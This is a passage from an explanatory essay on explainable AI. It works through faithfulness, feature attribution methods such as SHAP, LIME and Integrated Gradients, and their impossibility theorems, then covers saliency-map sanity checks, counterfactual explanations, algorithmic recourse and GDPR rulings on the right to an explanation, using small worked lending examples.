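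Unsound reasoning can still suggest that an explanation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, later uses 13 without comment, and gets the right perimeter. The written steps don't lead to that answer, so the model must have done part of the calculation outside the text. Barez and colleagues also want models whose internal reasoning is sound and readable. That is a sensible aim for designing models, but an explanation that accurately describes a model's bad reasoning is faithful.

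### Fidelity to behaviour and fidelity to process

Two programs can add a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. The other adds the units, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens. Both return 85 for 38 + 47. "The output is the sum of the inputs" is true of both programs for every pair. Any correct statement about how much each number contributed, or what the output would have been with 48 instead of 38, is also true of both.

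Then someone enters 100 + 7. The carrying program returns 107 if its author wrote it to handle any number of digits. The program that uses the table fails because the table has no entry for 100 + 7.

The programs also break in different ways. A wrong entry in the table makes one sum wrong. If the carrying program stops carrying from the units to the tens, 4,500 of the 10,000 sums are wrong by 10. An explanation that matches all the outputs has fidelity to behaviour. It has fidelity to process only if it also correctly describes the table or the carrying.

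According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers often blur this difference. Many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. A method would therefore fail the test if it correctly found that one adding program uses a table and the other carries digits. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption so that researchers can debate it, and do not claim that it is true.

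*Simulatability* measures how well a person or another model can predict a system's outputs with the help of an explanation. In a version that Jacovi and Goldberg attribute to Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, people try to predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, without access to the model. If they get 60 of 100 outputs right without explanations and 85 with them, the explanations have improved their accuracy by 25 percentage points. The explanation must not give away the output, as "we refused you because…" does. Researchers can avoid this by having people predict the outputs for new inputs.

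Simulatability measures fidelity to behaviour. Someone who learns that the table program adds its inputs can predict all 10,000 outputs. So can someone who wrongly believes that it carries digits, because that false explanation gives the same predictions. A printout of a network's parameters is true to the process but would hardly improve anyone's predictions. Simulatability is useful to a user who wants to predict a system's outputs on familiar kinds of input, but it cannot show whether an explanation describes what happens inside the system.

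Barez and colleagues define faithfulness using a stricter standard, *causal abstraction*. An explanation meets this standard if its parts correspond to parts of the computation, and changing a part of the computation has the effect that the explanation predicts.

The explanation of the carrying program has a part called "the carry". In 38 + 47, the units add up to 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens add up to 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. If the carry were 0, the result would be 75. To test this, an engineer finds the place in memory that holds the carry, changes the 1 to a 0 during the calculation, and checks whether the program returns 75. She could also copy in the carry from another calculation, such as 31 + 42, where it is 0. Researchers call this second method an interchange intervention.

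The carrying explanation passes if such changes have the predicted effect for other pairs of numbers too. It fails for the table program, which has no carry to change. The engineer could overwrite the entry for 38 + 47 with 75, but this would not change any other sum.

Researchers learn more by changing a value inside a network than by reading it. For example, the internal values of the networks that evaluated bracketed sums suggest that the networks kept a running total from left to right. To show that the networks used this total, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changed to match.

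Causal abstraction also eases the conflict between selection and completeness. The carrying explanation leaves out how the computer stores digits and which circuits add them, but it is still faithful because the parts it includes behave as described. A bank's short explanation to an applicant could also be faithful, if it includes the causes that mattered and the network responds to changes as the explanation predicts.

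This is much harder to establish for a network than for a program that a person wrote. The network may spread the carry across several units, so researchers have to work out which combination of units holds it. Barez and colleagues warn that changing internal values can have unintended effects, because language models spread their computations over many components. Researchers can also test only some of the possible changes and inputs, so an explanation that passes every test may still fail on an untried input, as the table did with 100 + 7.

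## Tracing an output back to its inputs

A bank can explain a refusal without examining the inside of its network by giving each entry in the application a number for how much it counted. Researchers call these numbers a feature attribution. In the three-term rule they are easy to find, because income adds 80 points and the late payments subtract 30. In a network, inputs interact, so there are several reasonable ways to divide the output among them, and they give different results.

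### Four methods on one example

Suppose a lender awards points by this formula:

f = 2a + b + 2ab

Here a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not, and b is 1 if she has savings and 0 if not. An applicant with both gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points. Most methods compare the input with a reference input called the baseline, which here is an applicant with neither, who gets 0. Two of the five points come from the job alone, one from the savings alone, and two from having both. The methods differ mainly in how they count those last two points.

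The *gradient* gives the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It is ∂f/∂a = 2 + 2b = 4 for the job and ∂f/∂b = 1 + 2a = 3 for the savings. Increasing a from 1 to 1.01 would raise the output from 5 to 5.04. Such a small change makes sense for an income or the brightness of a pixel, but means little for a job, which someone either has or doesn't have. Gradients in a network can vary erratically between similar inputs, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many noisy copies of the input.

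*LIME* makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. In the simplified version that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, it chooses the weights β that minimize

average of (β · x′ − f(x′))² + λ‖β‖²

where x′ stands for the altered copies and the last term is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Suppose the copies are the four possible applicants, who get 5, 2, 1 and 0 points. If all four count equally, and LIME ignores the penalty and may add a constant, the best fit is −0.5 + 3a + 2b, so the job gets 3 and the savings 2. Usually, copies closer to the original count more. If each missing item cuts a copy's influence to a third, the weights become 3.5 and 2.5, and with steeper discounts they approach the gradient's 4 and 3. The user's definition of "close" therefore affects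 the explanation.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a pay-out among players. It starts at the baseline, adds the applicant's facts one at a time, and averages what each fact adds over every possible order. If the job comes first it adds 2, and the savings then add 3. If the savings come first they add 1, and the job then adds 4. The job's average is (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and the savings' is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. With p inputs, the formula for input j is

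φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)]

where f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. SHAP is a widely used method that applies this idea to models, usually with a whole set of training records as the baseline. Seven inputs have 128 subsets and twenty have over a million, so SHAP normally works from a sample.

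*Integrated Gradients* moves in a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the actual input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ at the point x̄ + t(x − x̄) dt

In the example, both inputs equal t at each point on the line. The gradient for the job is 2 + 2t, which rises from 2 to 4 and averages 3. The gradient for the savings is 1 + 2t, which averages 2. These averages match the Shapley values because both methods split the interaction 2ab equally. The methods disagree for the function a²b, where the Shapley values are ½ and ½ but Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ and ⅓.

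The simplest approach is to remove one fact and see how the output changes. Without the job, the applicant's score drops by 4 points to 1. Without the savings, it drops by 3 points to 2.

| Method | Question | Job | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Removal | How much lower is the output without this input? | 4 | 3 | 7 |
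| LIME, all four copies equal | Which weighted sum best imitates the model nearby? | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | How much does this input add, averaged over all orders? | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the change builds up through this input on the way from the baseline? | 3 | 2 | 5 |

All of these numbers are correct. An applicant thinking of quitting her job needs to know that she would lose 4 points. A bank printing a breakdown of the 5 points needs 3 and 2, because 4 and 3 count the interaction twice.

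The choice of baseline affects the scores as much as the choice of method. In the three-term rule, an income of €40,000 contributes +80 points compared with an income of zero but −20 compared with an average of €50,000. For images, people often use an all-black picture as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. A black pixel then always scores zero, because xⱼ − x̄ⱼ is zero, even if the model recognized a black cat by its colour.

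SHAP has a similar problem. Its most common version fills in missing inputs with values from other people's records, whether or not they fit the applicant's other entries, so it may run the model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A "conditional" version uses only values that fit. But if postcode predicts income, this version can give postcode a large score even when the model uses income and ignores postcode.

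### Two lenders with the same scores

Suppose a strict lender requires both a job (a) and savings (b), so f = ab, and a lenient lender accepts either, so f = a + b − ab. Each lender approves an applicant who has both, since f = 1.

With the strict lender, whichever fact comes first adds 0 and the next adds 1. With the lenient lender, the first adds 1 and the next adds 0. Each fact therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5 with both lenders. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because the gradient for the job along the path is t for the strict lender and 1 − t for the lenient one, and both average 0.5.

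The applicant would therefore receive the same explanation from both lenders. If she lost her job, the strict lender would refuse her and the lenient one would still approve her. The attributions are correct, since the two facts contributed equally in both cases and their shares have to add up to 1, but they leave out what she needs to know, which is whether each lender would still approve her without the job.

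The gradient does contain it. At a = b = 1, the gradient is 1 for each fact with the strict lender and 0 for each with the lenient lender. Removing a fact gives the same numbers.

But the gradient can fail too. Suppose a third lender's network jumps from refusal to approval when a + b passes 1.5. This lender also requires both facts, yet the gradient at a = b = 1 is zero, because a slight change in either input doesn't affect the output. Researchers call this saturation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes Integrated Gradients as one way to address it, but Integrated Gradients makes the strict and lenient lenders look alike.

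A score of zero can also mislead. For f = a + b − 2ab, which is 1 only if exactly one fact is present, an applicant with both facts gets 0 and both Shapley values are 0, but removing either fact would change the output to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That may have been true, but a criterion that helps by itself but harms in combination with another could also average out to zero.

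### A theorem about what attributions cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends well beyond small examples like these. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear.

A method is *complete* if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline. In the first example, 3 + 2 = 5 − 0. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same number it would get if its function were the whole model. The common version of SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for models that are smooth enough. The gradient is not complete, as 4 + 3 = 7 shows.

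In a model without interactions, the two properties together determine the number each input gets. It is the value of the input's own function at the applicant's entry, minus that function's average over the baseline. The number therefore does not show whether the function is rising or falling at the applicant's entry.

Suppose an applicant earns €40,000 and the baseline is €30,000. In model A, income adds nothing at €30,000 and one point for every €1,000 above that. In model B, it adds 1.5 points for every €1,000 from €30,000 to €38,000, then subtracts one point for every €1,000 above €38,000. Income contributes 10 points in both models, so every complete and linear method gives it +10. A raise of €1,000 would increase the contribution to 11 in model A but reduce it to 9 in model B.

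The theorem treats the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output behaves when one input varies within a distance δ of its current value, and has two hypotheses, for instance that the score rises with income and that it falls. After seeing the attribution, the user decides whether to reject the first hypothesis, using a rule that may include some randomness.

*Specificity* is the probability that they keep the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that they reject it when the other one is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on each, and someone who always rejects achieves 0 and 1. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method

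specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of interpreting the numbers is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. A single training record outside it is enough. Second, the model could be any function in a rich class, which includes functions that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but weighted sums do not.

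The proof generalizes the example of models A and B. Whatever the function does near the applicant's income, changing it farther away can give the attribution any chosen value. A model that fits the first hypothesis can therefore have the same attribution as a model that fits the other. If a user who sees that attribution rejects the first hypothesis with probability q, specificity is at most 1 − q and sensitivity is at most q.

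The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because none of them guarantees completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP for later work. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. But without completeness, the numbers no longer add up to the output, and many users chose SHAP because its numbers do.

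A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the worst case. Model B scores income in an odd way, and if a bank knew that its own model's score never fell as income rose, it could rule Model B out. Training might also rarely produce models like Model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about random models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these models. The proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition. If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the model with a = 1 has an attribution of −0.64 but a slope of +1, so raising x raises the output. The signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is the case for 31% of the models.

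They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and used the same 20 test examples for all ten. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher when the input went up than when it went down, and whether the output changed much. Then they checked how well the attributions predicted these results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

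These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. To decide whether raising an input would raise the output, the researchers checked whether its attribution was above a cutoff. This can go wrong even with the three-term rule, where an income of €40,000 gets −20 against an average of €50,000, although every extra €1,000 adds two points. Someone who knew that the applicant earned less than average could interpret the −20 correctly. The cutoff may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better with each input's minimum as the baseline, since no value can be below the minimum. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of interpreting the numbers. The researchers add that other published work uses attributions in the same way, so the experiments test a real practice.

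### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model as many times as needed to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help, the bank can enter a higher income. Four runs, one for each combination of job and savings, fully show how the strict and lenient lenders treat those two facts.

Nobody can test every value of a continuous input, but a sample is enough if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. It asks whether changing a pixel's brightness by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, and it knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By the researchers' formula, five random trials on one pixel would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never produce a false positive.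 Ten pixels that may act together would require roughly 20,000 trials.

This growth is exponential, so the brute-force method soon becomes impractical for questions about many inputs at once. There are more efficient methods, such as searching for a mask over an image that changes the output, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody has established when they are reliable. Direct queries also require access to the model, which a bank has but an applicant usually doesn't. Even with access, people learn only about the inputs they think to test, so a hospital that tests the watermark learns nothing about a ruler at the edge of the image.

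### Steady advice and useful advice

People with nearly identical applications should arguably get nearly identical explanations. They can also reasonably expect an explanation to point to a change that would improve the decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that these two demands can conflict. Van Erven based their main example on his own repeated failure to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card, which he couldn't explain.

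Suppose software accepts a photo if there is enough contrast between the person and the background. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, and let the contrast be x². The user wants to raise the contrast by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. At x = 1, raising x to 3 works, but lowering it to −1 leaves the contrast unchanged. At x = −1, only lowering x works. Between −0.75 and 0.75, either direction works.

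To be useful as advice, an attribution must be positive at x = 1 and negative at x = −1. If it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user there would be advised to change nothing, even though they could fix the photo in two ways. The theorem extends this argument to show that, for any reasonable definition of what the user wants, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both useful in this sense and without jumps.

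Fokkema and colleagues tried several explanation methods on two rejected photos. For one photo, the gradient-based methods and one version of LIME correctly showed that the person and the background should differ more. For the other, no method distinguished the person from the background. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, another version of LIME gave them all a large positive score, and SHAP gave them all a tiny negative one. None of these results helps, because brightening or darkening the whole photo doesn't change the contrast.

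The conflict arises for any model in which some people have to raise an input, others have to lower it, and some can do either. It doesn't arise for a simple weighted sum. Fokkema and colleagues would give up smoothness before usefulness, but they also suggest listing all the directions that work, which seems the better solution. "Make the background lighter or darker" is good advice at x = 0, and the difficulty comes from forcing it into one number per input.

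### Pictures from an untrained network

A saliency map shows an image's scores as a coloured overlay. A map that traces a bird's outline looks like good evidence that the network recognized the bird. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by making the networks worse and checking whether the maps changed.

In one test, researchers replaced the learned parameters of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the input. They did the same with smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that is supposed to show what the network learned should change completely.

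The maps from the plain gradient changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse map. The maps hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, or for Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several stages, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, stopped matching the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, every background pixel gets zero whatever the network does, so the digit stands out because it is in the picture.

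In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Yet Integrated Gradients still produced maps that showed the shape of the digit in the image, which an analyst could easily have mistaken for a sensible explanation. The researchers also showed that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

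*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. In a photo with one main object, maps for a trained and an untrained network might both highlight that object. The researchers therefore put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object its network has to name. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

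This is a good reason not to dismiss Guided Backpropagation on the original test alone. Judging a map by its looks is still unreliable, since the maps in the original study looked convincing even for networks that had learned nothing useful. Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier. But passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map that changes when the parameters change could still be a poor explanation.

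### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. It bothered them when methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, or in which direction, but not when only the numbers differed, since they considered those impossible to compare.

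The researchers developed measures from these complaints. Suppose one method's top three inputs are late payments, income and debt ratio, in that order, and another's are income, late payments and age. The methods share two of their top three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Neither shared input has the same position in both rankings, so their rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, where each word is an input, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP both scored large patches and agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

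One study showed 25 people, 13 of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. Participants chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two used some measure of fidelity. The often-quoted finding that 86% of practitioners lack a principled solution therefore rests on 12 of these 14 people. The preference for intuitive explanations is more worrying than that percentage, because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

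*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements between attribution methods aren't real conflicts, because the methods calculate different quantities. On this view, a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same way of filling in missing inputs, the same path and the same set of altered copies of the input.

The three-term rule supports this reply. Its gradient is 2 for income, −1 for the debt ratio and −15 for late payments, so late payments rank first. If the bank multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that input, it gets 80, −35 and −30, so income ranks first. Both rankings are correct, and the rule is fully visible, so the difference isn't due to an opaque model. Krishna and colleagues found the same split in their data. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the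 input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, even for logistic regression.

Methods can also give different results because inputs interact or are correlated. *GRANITE* (2026) proposes dividing the possible inputs into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence. In the formula 2a + b + 2ab, a job is worth 4 points to everyone with savings and 2 points to everyone without. Once the lender separates these two groups, the methods give the same result for each, and "4 with savings, 2 without" is more informative than a single value of 3.

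*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that the methods agree more. This may reduce confusion, but agreement isn't evidence that an explanation is good. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about the strict and the lenient lender, yet neither shows the applicant that losing her job would matter to only one lender.

Even with a single method and a fixed baseline, attributions can change when the bank replaces its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP gives different attributions for different types of model even when they make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the developers retrain, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs.

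Suppose a bank records income in two nearly identical columns, one taken from the application form and the other from bank statements. One training run may produce a network that relies on the form, and the next an equally accurate network that relies on the statements. A faithful ranking of the inputs would therefore put a different column first for each network. The proposed solution is to average the attributions over many trained networks, which ranks the two columns equally. That would suit an applicant who only needs to know that her income counted, but an engineer who finds an error in the bank statements would still have to check which column the network in use relies on.

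## Counterfactual explanations and the reasons owed to people

A bank can explain a refusal by telling the applicant what would have changed the outcome, without dividing the score among the inputs: "We refused your loan because you earn €40,000. If you had earned €45,000, we would have approved it." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such statements, which they called counterfactual explanations, for automated decisions, whether favourable or not. Each one gives the values that the model received and states what it would have returned if some of them had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the changes are as small as possible, so the explanation describes the nearest input with a different output.

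### Finding the nearest input

Under the three-term rule (2 × income − debt ratio − 15 × late payments), the applicant scores 15 and needs 25. Any one of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score | Distance in raw numbers | Distance relative to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €40,000 to €45,000 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio from 35% to 25% | 25 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Late payments from 2 to 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 |

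For a network, software has to search for the nearest input. Wachter and colleagues use the formula

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's input, x′ is an altered version of it, f is the model, y′ is the desired output (here 25), and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving far from the real applicant. The software finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to 25. This is much like training, except that the search adjusts the input and keeps the parameters fixed.

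The result depends on d. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values from the median. The last column of the table assumes deviations of €10,000 for income, 8 points for the debt ratio and 1 for late payments. The higher income is then the nearest change. In raw numbers, the nearest is one fewer late payment. It would also be the nearest if the bank's customers had more similar incomes, with a deviation of €4,000, because the raise would then count as 1.25. The applicant would get a different explanation although neither she nor the model had changed.

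Adding up absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. If the bank squared the scaled differences instead, the nearest successful applicant would have an income of €42,900, a debt ratio of 34.1% and 1.78 late payments, which is impossible because the number of late payments must be whole.

Wachter and colleagues found the same problem with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared differences, one Black student's counterfactual had a race of −0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the formula above, it was a white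 student with the original grades and an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.

### Why the model can stay closed

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. They doubt that anyone could convey that logic to a layperson, since modern networks can have over ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items. Companies also resist disclosing their models, because they want to protect trade secrets and prevent people from gaming the system, but a counterfactual reveals very little of the model.

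The applicant doesn't get access to the model's inner workings, though the bank may have it. Efficient searches for counterfactuals use the network's gradients, and even a crude search has to run the model many times.

Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by entering the altered values and seeing what the model returns. Counterfactuals can also distinguish the strict lender from the lenient one in the job and savings example, which Shapley values could not. The strict lender would tell a successful applicant, "Without your job, we would have refused you," and the lenient one would say, "We would have refused you only if you had neither a job nor savings."

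These statements are faithful to the system's behaviour, but they don't describe its process or justify its decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes you are trustworthy because you are a Capricorn. "If you were a Leo, I wouldn't trust you" would be a correct explanation of that belief and a good reason to contest it.

Counterfactual explanations work much less well for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial example, a photograph altered imperceptibly to change a classifier's output, is itself a counterfactual. Telling someone that the software would have recognised her dog if thousands of pixels had been very slightly different doesn't help her. They conclude that researchers need a better way to describe what real images look like before anyone can rely on counterfactuals to explain how images are classified.

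### Who chooses the counterfactual

Suppose the bank's model also subtracts 10 points from anyone born abroad, and that this is why an applicant scores 15 instead of 25. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant either "If you had been born here, we would have approved your loan" or "If you had earned €5,000 more, we would have approved your loan." A bank that wants to avoid a lawsuit will give the second explanation, which leaves out the penalty for being born abroad.

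Wachter and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. In their law school example, the explanations for white students never suggested a change of race, even though the model used race. To find systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions rather than explanations of individual ones.

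They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. The applicant could then pick the change that suits her, and the list could include changes in opposite directions, which Fokkema and colleagues showed that a single score per input cannot always express. But the bank would still write the list, and to find out whether her birthplace mattered, the applicant or somebody acting for her would need to choose the questions.

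### Changing an entry and changing a life

The nearest counterfactual may require a change that nobody can make. The applicant can't undo last year's late payment or become younger. Researchers call the ability to obtain a better decision through one's own actions *recourse*. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ustun and colleagues, in one of the first studies of recourse, looked for sequences of actions that reverse a linear model's decision. People also differ in which actions they can take. Working longer hours, for example, may be possible for one applicant but not for another who has a child to look after. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses this need to fit recourse to the individual.

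Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactual explanations tell people which conditions they need to meet, but not how to meet them. The search for a counterfactual changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in life a change in one often changes others.

Suppose the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments, so the applicant pays €14,000 a year. After reading that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, she takes a job with that salary. She needs a car to get to work, and the car loan raises her payments to €18,900. Her debt ratio is now 42%, and she scores 90 − 42 − 30 = 18. The bank's statement was true, but she acted on it and still can't get the loan.

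The bank's figure of €45,000 can also be too high. If she gets a raise in her present job, her payments become a smaller share of her income. At €43,600 her debt ratio falls to 32.1%, and she already passes with a score of 87.2 − 32.1 − 30 = 25.1.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the smallest set of actions, using a causal model that describes how each quantity affects the others. They first infer facts particular to this person, here the €14,000 in payments, from her data. They then set the quantity she would act on, such as her income, to a new value. Finally, they recalculate everything that depends on that quantity, including her debt ratio, and check the decision.

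However, banks rarely have such a causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports that Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. They proposed methods that find actions with a high probability of success when researchers know which quantities affect which others but not by how much. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that these methods gave more reliable recommendations than non-probabilistic ones, but the tests used synthetic data.

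Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them. They are right about one important use, which is finding errors. If the bank's letter gives an applicant's income as €30,000 when she earns €40,000, she can see the mistake, and correcting it needn't affect anything else in her life. But the reply is weak for someone deciding whether to change jobs, because a new job could affect other parts of her life too.

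Wachter and colleagues promise only to explain what would change the result under the current model, so even good advice can become outdated. Suppose the applicant gets her raise to €45,000, and her debt payments rise with it, so her ratio stays at 35%. Meanwhile the bank has retrained its model, which now subtracts 20 points for each late payment. She scores 90 − 35 − 40 = 15, the same as before. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) belongs to a line of research on making recourse more robust, but a bank could also promise to honour its letter for a year, which is a commitment about future decisions that no explanation of a past decision can provide.

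### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that the law authorises. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved."

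The word "explanation" appears in the GDPR only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as something companies could give anyway.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided otherwise. It first held, in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, that a credit agency that sells a score to a lender is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

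In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court then considered what the person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her, by an automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. To explain the score, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

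The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

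The GDPR therefore requires an account of the procedure in terms the person can follow, not an account of the internal computation. The word "actually" rules out a reason that merely sounds good. But the court also accepts that a counterfactual might be enough, although a counterfactual only describes how the output varies with the input. The judgment doesn't make every true counterfactual sufficient, because the court was discussing profiling of the kind in this case and left that assessment to the Vienna court. A bank that mentions income but leaves out place of birth would struggle to argue that it had explained the principles it actually applied.

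The customer can't check the explanation if the formula is secret. The court held that a company which claims a trade secret must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, and that Austria couldn't exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule. An official may then see the formula even if the customer doesn't. But the official's task under the ruling is to weigh secrecy against her right of access, not to test whether the explanation she received is faithful.

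### The EU AI Act

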